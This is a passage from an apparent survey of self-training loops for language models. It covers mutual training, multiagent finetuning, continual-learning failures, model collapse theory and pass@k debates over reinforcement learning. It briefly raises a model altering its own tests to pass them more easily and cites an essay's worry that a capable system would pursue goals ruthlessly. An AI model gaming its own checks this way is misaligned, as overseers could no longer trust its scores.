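When half the training data was synthetic, each model became much better at the other's subject and hardly changed at its own. The science model's perplexity on mathematics fell from about 6 to 3.3, although it never saw the mathematics model's private dataset directly. It got some of that dataset's information from the other model's outputs, which were continuations of prompts taken from it. When all the training data was synthetic, both models got worse at their own subjects.

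A small calculation shows how knowledge can spread this way and why the original data still matter. Suppose model B's original data show that some quantity is 10, while model A has no data about it and starts with a guess of 0. In each round, B averages three numbers: the value in its original data and both models' latest estimates. A averages only the two estimates.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
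|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's estimate | 0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Model B's estimate | 10 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 9.4 |

B gets worse at first because it learns from A's less accurate outputs, but B's original data gradually pull both models towards 10. If B discards those data, both models reach 5 after one round and stay there, in complete agreement but wrong.

Vu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Under suitable conditions, the models' average estimates approach the truth even if some models began with too little data to determine it. At best, the exchange can approach the performance of a single model with access to all the original data. The experiments fit this limit, since neither model in the table ended with a lower loss on any subject than that subject's specialist had at the start. Exchanging outputs can therefore make an individual model more capable without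 raising the level of the best model in the group.

The models also became more alike. The researchers converted the outputs of two Llama models into vectors that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. With half synthetic data, similarity over 15 rounds rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. On public text, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64, but it also rose to 0.59 without any synthetic data, so some of this increase would have happened anyway. As models grow more alike, training on each other's outputs helps them less, and a vote among them becomes less useful because they tend to make the same mistakes.

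These were short experiments with two or three small models, and the new data in each round were entirely synthetic. Text from the internet would include some new human writing, which could keep the models improving or slow their convergence.

### Models with different roles

If models that learn from one another tend to converge, a developer might keep a loop going by training them to differ. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) made several copies of one language model and assigned some to write answers and others to criticise and improve them.

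For each mathematics problem, three writers answer independently. Each critic then reads a summary of the others' answers and writes a new answer, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Each writer trains only on its own first answers that match the winning answer. Each critic trains on discussions that ended in the winning answer, including some that began with it and some that began with a different one. Because each copy of the model has its own training set, small differences between copies can grow instead of disappearing. The researchers used the true answers only for testing.

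They tested the method on competition problems from the three easiest of five difficulty levels, with 500 for training and another 500 for testing. The table shows percent accuracy for two small open models.

| Method | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| Vote among three answers | 47.2 | 16.8 |
| Discussion and vote, no training | 53.4 | 18.2 |
| Discussion and vote, one trained model in every role | 56.8 | 19.2 |
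| Discussion and vote, separately trained models | 58.8 | 22.5 |
| The same after five rounds of training | 66.0 | 28.2 |

Much of Phi-3's early gain came from discussion, which needs no training. After one round, training the models separately added only 2 points for Phi-3, about the same as the standard error. The benefit became clearer over five rounds, as the separately trained models kept improving while a single model peaked after the first round and then got worse. Subramaniam and colleagues found that the single model's answers became much less varied, while the separate models' answers stayed varied or became more so.

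Models with different roles therefore kept improving in this loop for longer than a single model did. But five rounds on one set of problems don't show that the improvement would continue, and the models still relied on a vote to decide what was correct. If all the copies share a mistake from the original model, giving them different roles may not reveal it. The scores also come from a group of models working together, which costs much more to train and run than a single model. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest training one model on the results of the discussions, but left this for later work.

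### Language models in a sealed data centre

One sceptical argument is that even billions of varied language models could run in a sealed data centre for thousands of years, with no people and no new human data, and still not produce anything like modern science and industry. The essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for "artificial superintelligence") bases this kind of doubt on a comparison with human history. People have much the same brains as they did in the Stone Age, yet over many generations they developed language, science and technology without textbooks from outside. The essay attributes this to people's ability to pursue goals and learn from the results, and argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating human text.

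Its writer develops the argument in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. If the models in the data centre invent a new field, they have to store what they learn somewhere. The writer argues that notes are not enough, because a new field consists of many connected ideas that take time to absorb. If competent people who lived a century before linear algebra were asked to invent it, but each person was replaced after an hour, they could leave notes for their successors, but nobody would have time to understand the notes well enough to add to them. So training would have to build the new ideas into the models' weights, and something would have to decide which ideas were worth keeping. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, errors would build up until the process failed.

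Experiments with self-judgement give this last step some support. In R-Zero, the voted answers became less accurate as the questions got harder, and the small models that practised addition failed when they trained on too many of their own mistakes. The argument is weaker for mathematics, because a sealed data centre can contain a proof checker. The writer accepts that a dependable test of ideas could keep the process on course, but doubts that language models could use one to make open-ended progress. The writer's main concern is that any system capable of such progress would pursue its objective ruthlessly.

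One commenter objects that inventing things is part of human behaviour, so a sufficiently good imitator of people would invent things too. The writer replies that a language model can imitate someone who knows a subject, and the same person after another month of study, but hasn't learned the process that leads from one to the other. No experiment settles this point. The comparison with history also doesn't show that a closed system can succeed, because people were never sealed off from the world. When they planted a crop or built a bridge, they learned something from the result that nobody had known before.

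Another reply is that current systems aren't sealed either. A language model that works as an agent can search for information, run programs, analyse new measurements and reach conclusions that no person has reached. A developer could add those conclusions to the next model's training data. This answers the claim that language models can't contribute to further progress, but it doesn't show what they could do in a sealed data centre. Sceptics also distinguish between a new result that an expert can understand at once and a new field that takes weeks to learn. Agents have clearly produced new results of that kind, so the argument is about new fields.

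### Models that help build their successors

Commercial developers use their models for more than a simple loop of generating and training. A model can write text that its successor trains on, such as practice problems, but it can also shape the successor through computer code, experimental results or suggestions about how to train. If it finds an error in the training program, for example, its successor may improve without training on any text the model wrote.

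Vu and colleagues found that Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 partly on model-written "textbooks", and that Phi-3's developers also reported using model-written text. But most developers have published little about their training data since 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much model-written text they used to train their latest models or how much it helped.

The ordinary self-training loop leaves the number of weights unchanged, but a better training method can remove that limit. Suppose a model discovers how to get the same result with half the computing. By the rule that the best number of weights and the best amount of data each grow with the square root of computing, the developer could then train a successor with about 1.4 times as many weights on about 1.4 times as much data, without using more computing. Trial runs can also add outside information by showing whether a training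 method works, which the model that suggested it could not have known for certain.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that in 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data only about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later, they had practically mastered the test. Anthropic also says that Claude writes most of the company's code, though the figures differ between the headlines of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

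The share of code that a model writes is a poor guide to how much faster the company builds its next model. The Next Web reports that people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude produces it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

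1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose that writing code takes 60% of the time needed to develop a model, and that Claude makes this part ten times as fast. Development would then be about 2.2 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, development would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% of the work would take as long as before.

For model development to sustain itself without people, each improvement in a model would have to lead to a large enough improvement in the next. Suppose that people's work improves a model by 10 points on some scale, and that every point gained enables the model to add r points to its successor. If people then stopped contributing, the total improvement over all generations would be

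10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 / (1 − r), as long as r is less than 1.

The total is 20 points if r = 0.5 and 100 if r = 0.9. Either way, the models help a great deal, but progress eventually stops without further work by people. Improvement continues without limit only if r is 1 or more, and r would have to stay that high even as the easiest improvements ran out.

Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress could slow, perhaps for lack of energy or chips. Models could do more and more of the work while people still direct it. Or models could take over the whole process of building their successors. Anthropic considers a slowdown unlikely because it sees no sign of one, and places itself in the second scenario. But steady progress doesn't show that r is close to 1, because the company also keeps adding people, computing power and data. Any of these could keep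 its models improving even if the models contributed little to their successors.

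## Running the loop without an end

If each model helps to build the next, a developer could keep training the same model instead of releasing separate successors. *AI 2027*, a forecast from 2025, describes this happening at a fictional company called OpenBrain. It calls "finishes training" "a bit of a misnomer" even for an early model, Agent-1, because OpenBrain keeps updating it with more data and retraining parts of it to fix weaknesses. Agent-2 never finishes training, and OpenBrain updates its weights every day using data that the previous day's version generated. The company also filters these data and adds human work and new tasks, so the training doesn't rely only on the model's own outputs.

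As of late 2026, no major developer appears to have publicly described a general-purpose model that learns in this way. Developers release numbered versions and publish little about the training in between. The closest public example is a narrower model that suggests code. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that it retrains this model on which suggestions users accept and reject, and releases new versions several times a day. The model learns from its own outputs, but users' reactions supply an outside signal.

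Updating one set of weights for a long time can cause problems that may not appear in the first few rounds. The model can forget earlier skills, lose its ability to learn new ones, or stop trying different approaches.

### Forgetting earlier skills

A network uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that improves one skill can damage another. Suppose a tiny model multiplies two inputs by two weights, both equal to 1, and adds the results. For the inputs (1, 1) the right answer is 2, which the model gives. For the inputs (1, 0) the right answer is 0, but the model gives 1. Training on the second problem alone lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the other unchanged, because its input was 0. The model now gives 1 instead of 2 for the first problem. Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both problems, and training on both together would find them.

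Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that a model can lose knowledge without an immediate drop in its score on old tasks, the usual sign of forgetting. They define forgetting as a loss of consistency in a model's predictions. Suppose a model gives a coin a 70% chance of landing heads, simulates a toss from that prediction, and trains on the result. It has learned nothing about the coin, so its prediction should stay at 70% on average. It could rise to 75% after heads as long as it fell to about 58% after tails. If the average changes, the update has destroyed information. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating, which revises every possibility in proportion to the evidence, never forgets. The neural networks in their experiments forgot under every type of training tested, and forgetting rose sharply when the task changed.

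A model that keeps training on its own outputs can forget what it learned earlier. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model reads a passage, writes its own notes on it, and fine-tunes on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that improve the model's later answers. After training on its notes, the model answered 47.0% of questions about a passage without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But as the model trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell, though it didn't collapse completely. A model that updated itself this way every day would need some way to protect what it had already learned.

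### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the total is negative for every training example, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change them and the unit stays inactive. Weights can also grow so large that an ordinary update hardly changes what the network does.

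A network with this problem has trained for so long that it learns a new task less well than a fresh network would. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained an image network on a series of 2,000 tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% at the end, about what a simple linear model achieves. Regularly resetting a small number of little-used units largely prevented the decline.

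These networks were small and started from random weights. The result shows that ordinary training can make a network gradually lose its ability to learn, but not how many updates a large pre-trained language model could go through before the same thing happened.

### Running out of variety

Reinforcement learning depends on variety among a model's attempts, and it tends to use that variety up. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 40% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the score behind each choice changes in proportion to

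probability of the choice × (its reward − average reward).

The common method's score changes by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the rare method's by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Adding these amounts to the scores makes the common method about 4.6 times as likely as the rare one, up from 4 times. Further updates keep widening the gap, although both methods are equally correct. If only the rare method works on some harder problem, the model may hardly ever try it.

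Researchers track this with entropy, H, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. The number e^H is roughly how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that in runs without any measure to preserve entropy, the reward R closely followed

R = −a · e^H + b,

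where a and b are constants fitted to the run. Suppose a is 0.25 and b is 0.75. A model that chooses among two equally likely tokens on average has a reward of 0.25. At 1.4 tokens the reward is 0.40, and at 1 token, when there is no variety left, it is 0.50. The model can't go beyond 0.50 on this curve, because it has no more variety to give up.

In these experiments, most of the improvement in performance and most of the drop in entropy came early in training. Cui and colleagues traced the drop to tokens that were likely and better rewarded than average. When they limited the updates on a small share of these tokens, entropy stayed higher and the results improved. The formula therefore describes one way of training, not a limit on what the model could learn.

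### Rise and collapse in self-training on code

Sometimes a model's performance falls instead of leveling off. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming problems, with a reward of one for a program that passed its tests and zero otherwise. In one run of 200 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps and then fell to almost zero. The problems and the reward stayed the same throughout. Lin attributes the fall to continued training on a narrow set of patterns that had earned rewards, which eroded the model's broader programming skill.

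Lin did the 200-step run only once. For the main experiment, Lin ran chains of ten 20-step training runs, each starting from the result of the one before, and compared three remedies. The first kept a record of earlier runs and used it to decide how to begin the next. The second went back to the best-scoring step of each run and stopped the next run about three steps after the point where the previous one had peaked. The third replaced the basic training method with group relative policy optimization, the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved at the end of the chain.

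| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| Record of earlier runs | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| Early stopping | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| Group relative policy optimization | 6.8 | 20.7 |
| Group relative policy optimization with early stopping | – | 17.0 |

The averages come from three to five chains each, and most of the differences could be due to chance. Early stopping and the better training method each nearly doubled the 7B model's final score. But the model solved 25% of the problems before any training, so on average none of the remedies left it better than it began. Combining the two didn't reliably help either. In one of the three combined chains, the model did well for nine runs, reaching 65% in the seventh, and then fell to zero in the tenth.

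A common safeguard, penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy, didn't prevent the collapse. In three consecutive runs of 50 steps, the model without a penalty ended at 6%, 75% and 22%, and the model with a fixed penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each new run to the damaged model from the previous run.

The shorter runs are weaker evidence of collapse than the 200-step run. Lin reports that the 7B model's score fell by about 17 points on average between its peak and the end of a run. But the peak is the highest of about 20 noisy readings, so it will be too high. In each run, 30 problems were set aside for testing. If each reading came from one attempt at each problem, a model with a steady 25% success rate would show a peak about 15 points above its average by luck alone. Noise like this can't explain the 200-step run's fall from 81% to almost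 zero.

Results on different test sets also conflict. On one set, the 7B model scored 12.3% after five basic runs, while an untrained 32B model scored 37.7%. On another, the 7B model scored higher, 41.5% to 34.2%.

Lin claims only that the choice of remedy matters for these two models, on this kind of task, with this kind of reward. In a single short run, another model, Gemma-3-4B, rose from 0% to 33% and then fell back to 0%. The paper is a preprint, and its list of references still contains placeholders.

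DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved over 10,400 steps, which makes it a clear counterexample to any general rule. It was a far larger model and trained on a large, varied set of problems, whereas each of Lin's runs used only 50. Nobody has tested which difference matters most, but a small set gives a model more opportunity to learn habits that work only on those problems.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

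A run that avoids collapse still tends to level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to study how. They fitted each run's success rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 hours. It reaches 40% after 1,000 hours, 52% after 4,000 and 56% after 9,000. After 99,000 hours it reaches 59.6%, so the last 90,000 hours add 3.6 percentage points.

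In one run of 100,000 hours, researchers fitted a curve to the earlier results, and the later results followed it closely. Developers can use such a curve to compare methods without paying for a full run of each.

A good fit doesn't prove that a real limit exists, because the formula always has a ceiling. That ceiling, A, also describes one model trained by one method on one kind of problem. Larger models, longer answers and larger batches of attempts all raised it. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, although this gave the model no new information or problems. Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards or order the problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling.

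In a loop without an end, more computing alone therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. Continuing to improve at the same pace requires repeated changes to the model, the method or the problems, and in these experiments people made those changes.

### One long run or repeated fresh starts

A developer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the data from each round, discarding the weights and training the original model again. STaR and ReST-EM both worked this way, and in ReST-EM it helped to preserve performance on other tests. Each new model learns from the solutions that earlier models found, but starts with the original model's general skills, ability to learn and variety of outputs.

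A model trained from a fresh start will still learn any wrong answers from earlier models that passed the check. It also has to relearn everything, which takes more compute as the data grows. Suppose a loop adds the same amount of data every day. After a year, a developer who trained only on each day's new data would have processed 365 days' worth. One who restarted every day and trained on everything so far would have processed 1 + 2 + … + 365 = 66,795 days' worth, or 183 times as much.

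Restarting from a recent good version takes less compute. Lin took copies of the 7B model from different points in the 200-step run and trained each for 20 more steps.

| Starting copy | Success rate at the start | At the end | Average over the new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50, at the peak | 63% | 81% | 27% |
| Step 100, declining | 31% | 77% | 31% |
| Step 150, collapsed | 41% | 0% | 24% |

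Lin concludes from the final scores that the choice of starting point matters a great deal. But the averages are nearly the same, and the supposedly collapsed copy began with a higher score than the declining one. The scores vary too much for a single run from each copy to show how much the choice matters.

Another approach is to keep updating the same weights but change them less. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a worked demonstration, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards those the teacher assigns at each point in that answer. The student therefore learns to do without a demonstration what the model could already do with one.

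Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model imitate someone else's wording, which can change many behaviours unrelated to the new skill. Here, the model practises on its own wording and changes mainly where the demonstration makes a difference. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this taught new skills better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused much less forgetting, and that one model could learn several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. This makes long-term updating safer, but the demonstrations come from outside, so the method doesn't provide an endless supply of things to learn. It also works only if the model can already make use of the demonstrations.

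### When outside input fades to nothing

Even if better training methods solved all these problems, the loop could still get too little outside information. Hector Zenil of King's College London studied this case in the paper now titled *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). His theorem applies to a model that learns to match its training data, when a shrinking share of that data comes from outside and the latest model generates the rest.

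Let P be the true distribution, meaning the real frequencies of everything the model should learn, and let Q(t) be the model's own distribution in round t. If α(t) is the outside share, the next model trains on the mixture

α(t) · P + (1 − α(t)) · Q(t).

A perfect learner would match this mixture exactly, so each round would multiply the difference between the model and the truth by 1 − α(t). If the outside share is always 10%, only about 0.5% of the original difference remains after 50 rounds. If the share is zero, the model imitates itself perfectly and the difference never changes.

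Real learners make mistakes in every round, and outside data pull the model back towards the truth. Without outside data, random mistakes accumulate, so the model's average drifts away from the true one, while finite samples steadily remove rare content. Zenil's theorem originally held that the same must happen whenever the share of outside data approaches zero, even if it never reaches zero.

A later version of the paper corrects this claim as too strong. Suppose the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It approaches zero, but for a perfect learner the remaining difference after n rounds is

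1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

which also approaches zero. The model therefore converges to the truth. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original difference remains forever. What matters for a perfect learner is whether the outside shares, added up over all rounds, grow without limit.

If an imperfect learner adds a random mistake of the same typical size each round, the expected squared error from these mistakes grows without limit, even when the shares of outside data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It grows about a third as fast as it would with no outside data. The mistakes have to shrink as well, for example because the training sets keep growing. This agrees with Bakshi and Chakraborty's result that the share of fresh text can fall towards zero if the dataset grows fast enough.

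The theorem also assumes that only imitation guides the training. The paper distinguishes these loops from loops with an outside standard, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a measurement. A loop with such a standard belongs to the second group even if the model generates all the training data. The table applies this distinction to some of the loops described so far.

| Loop | What enters from outside in later rounds | Does the theorem cover it? |
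|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 trained on its own unprompted text | Nothing | Yes |
| Models that learn only from one another's outputs | Nothing | Yes |
| Original data kept and all outputs added | The same original data, as a shrinking share | No, because old outputs stay in the mixture |
| STaR, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof | Verdicts from answer keys, programs or a proof checker | No |
| AlphaZero and *Absolute Zero* | Results from the rules of a game or a Python interpreter | No |
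| R-Zero and other loops that use votes | Nothing about which answers are correct | Not directly |
| Small models that learned to add longer numbers | Longer problems, without answers | Not directly |

The last two rows are the hardest to classify. When a loop uses voting, the vote changes which outputs the model learns from, so the model doesn't simply imitate itself and Zenil's equations don't describe the loop. The data processing inequality still rules out new information about the world, but not new skill, as the models that practised addition showed. Voted rewards can also fail, as they did in R-Zero.

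A judge that keeps training on the outputs it judges doesn't count as an outside standard, and Zenil's paper suggests that a judge from the same family of models may not be fully independent either. The researchers compared how 26 versions of language models predicted sequences of digits, and isolated the part of each model's predictions that no combination of a set of simple programs could explain. This part correlated more strongly within families (0.47) than between them (0.29). The researchers call the finding exploratory because they chose this test after seeing another result.

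Popular accounts often leave out the theorem's conditions. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* presents the theorem as showing that self-training is futile, although its text does mention outside input. Web Directions' *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs* objects that the theorem describes a system nobody is building, and says that self-play, verifiable rewards and filtered synthetic data work because something outside the model corrects it. That is a fair answer to Hackaday's headline but goes slightly too far, because researchers do build loops that rely on the model's own judgement. A developer who runs out of problems with dependable checks may be tempted to use such loops more.

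The theorem also doesn't imply that people must stay involved. The paper notes that a highly autonomous system could keep looking for outside evidence, and that a more capable one might design better experiments and tests. The model in *AI 2027* could train every day without people and still fall outside the theorem, as long as its work kept producing results it could not decide for itself. If it also changed its own tests as it improved, those tests would have to remain independent of it, or it could raise its score by making them easier to pass.

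## Testing whether the trained model can do anything new

A model may score higher after training because it solves new problems, or only because it more often solves problems it could already solve. To tell these apart, researchers give the original model and the trained one many attempts at each problem and count how many problems each model solves at least once. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

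### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to make ten attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result for a single problem can easily change from one set of ten to the next. Researchers get a steadier figure by making a larger number of attempts, n, counting the successes, c, and calculating how often a random choice of k of those attempts would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

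Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in two attempts out of ten. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with the observed success rate of 20% as p, gives 49%. On average, this formula underestimates pass@k.

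When pass@k is estimated from only k attempts per problem, a problem scores 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A score of 0 is weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

Suppose the original model can solve 90% of the problems in a test, but only 2% of its attempts at each of those problems succeed. After training, it can solve only 70% of the problems, but 90% of its attempts at each of those succeed. The table shows pass@k for the model before and after training, as a percentage.

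| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.8 | 7.0 | 24.9 | 65.3 | 89.5 |
| Trained model | 63.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The two curves cross at about 75 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but it can no longer solve a fifth of the test's problems. A developer who measured only pass@1 would not notice this. If the training is repeated in a loop, the lost ability carries forward, because the next round can only reinforce solutions that the model still produces.

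### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an outside check scores each attempt. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competitions. They also tested models that write programs and one that answers mathematical questions about images.

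In all three fields, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the original 32B model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts.

The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the original 7B model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original never solved. Under the lenient formal definition, solving that one problem would count as expanding the capability boundary.

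Yue and colleagues also followed one 7B model through a longer run on competition problems, with 2,000 for training and another 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
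| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only about 3 points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Most of what the model learned therefore seems to have been specific to the problems it was trained on. This was a single run without error ranges, but the decline in pass@256 is steady on both sets.

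Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly. Penalising the model for moving away from the original left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. Sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature, to restore some of its lost variety, closed only part of the gap between it and the original model. Six versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results.

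A model trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better than the original model, however many attempts each was allowed. Training can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve, but here the new ability came from a teacher model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They showed that an original model gives a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this evidence is thin because it covers only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Their pass@k comparisons are much more extensive and started a dispute that continues.

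### Lucky guesses

Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A language model guesses better than that, so with this many attempts its score may be partly luck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. A smaller language model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

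The original model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam appeared after the original model's training data ended. Training made less difference on two easier sets of problems, where the original model soon reached sound solutions, and it made no difference on Minerva.

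Yue and colleagues had already checked whether the models reached correct answers by guessing. They read each model's solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of the original model's six (leaving out an ambiguous case) and four of the trained model's six. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing rarely produces a program that passes every test.

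However, one of the two AIME solutions printed as examples of an original model's correct reasoning contains two mistakes. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four items on a list. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the mistakes cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and the answer is right. The method was sound, but a strict judge would reject the solution.

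Lucky guesses therefore probably explain part of the original models' success on the AIME. They are a poor explanation for the results in programming.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a reward for correct answers improves reasoning. It assumes that sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to lead to the right answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts contain sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest, with flawed reasoning, reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Under group relative policy optimization, the average advantage is +1.46 for attempts with sound reasoning and −0.36 for those with flawed reasoning, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

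This mechanism amplifies sound reasoning that the model already produces. The improvement in these experiments came from the model's own attempts, but people supplied the problems and the correct answers.

### Training for longer

Another objection, made by Liu, Diao and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), is that most experiments stop too early. As Yao, Yu and colleagues describe it in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), earlier studies often ended training after a few hundred steps, before the models had explored enough to find new kinds of solution. The *ProRL* team trained a model for much longer on its own attempts, with rewards from an outside check, and periodically replaced the reference copy that limits how far the model can move. They reported solutions of a kind that the original model had not produced. But according to Wen and colleagues, the team also acknowledged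 a loss in pass@k, so the evidence is mixed.

Wen and colleagues cite a clearer case, in which the developers of the model AceReason-Nemotron found statistically significant gains in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts. The gains were especially persistent in programming, which conflicts with Yue and colleagues' programming results.

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that the capability boundary first shrinks, as training reinforces what the model already does often, and later grows. Suppose a model has three methods for some type of problem. The common method gives the right answer half the time, the rare method always does, and the useless method never does. As in the earlier example of two correct methods, each method's score changes in proportion to probability × (reward − average reward).

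| | Common method | Rare method | Useless method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability early in training | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| Change in score | +0.115 | +0.015 | −0.130 |
| Probability later in training | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Change in score | +0.005 | +0.010 | −0.015 |

Early in training, the common method's score rises almost eight times as fast as the rare method's. By the time the average reward reaches 0.495, the common method's reward of 0.5 is barely above average, and the rare method's score rises twice as fast as the common method's. Once the average passes 0.5, the common method's score starts to fall.

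This works only if the rare method earns a higher reward than the common one and the model tries it occasionally.

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the standard way and, separately, with a version that only makes worse-than-average attempts less likely. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 was 46.7% for both the original model and the one given standard training, and 66.7% after training on failures alone, a gain of six problems out of 30. But training on failures also made the model's outputs more varied than the original's, which means more different guesses among its 256 attempts.

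In Yao and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the original model scored 28.1% with one attempt and 100% with 256, which shows that pass@k can be a poor measure of ability when guessing is easy. They report pass@k only for the finished models, so the experiment doesn't show a real model's boundary shrinking and then growing. The reported gains came from the model's own attempts and an answer key.

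### Models that use tools

More attempts can't always make up for too few steps within an attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model that knows neither fact has to search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, it will fail no matter how many times it tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* therefore varies both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

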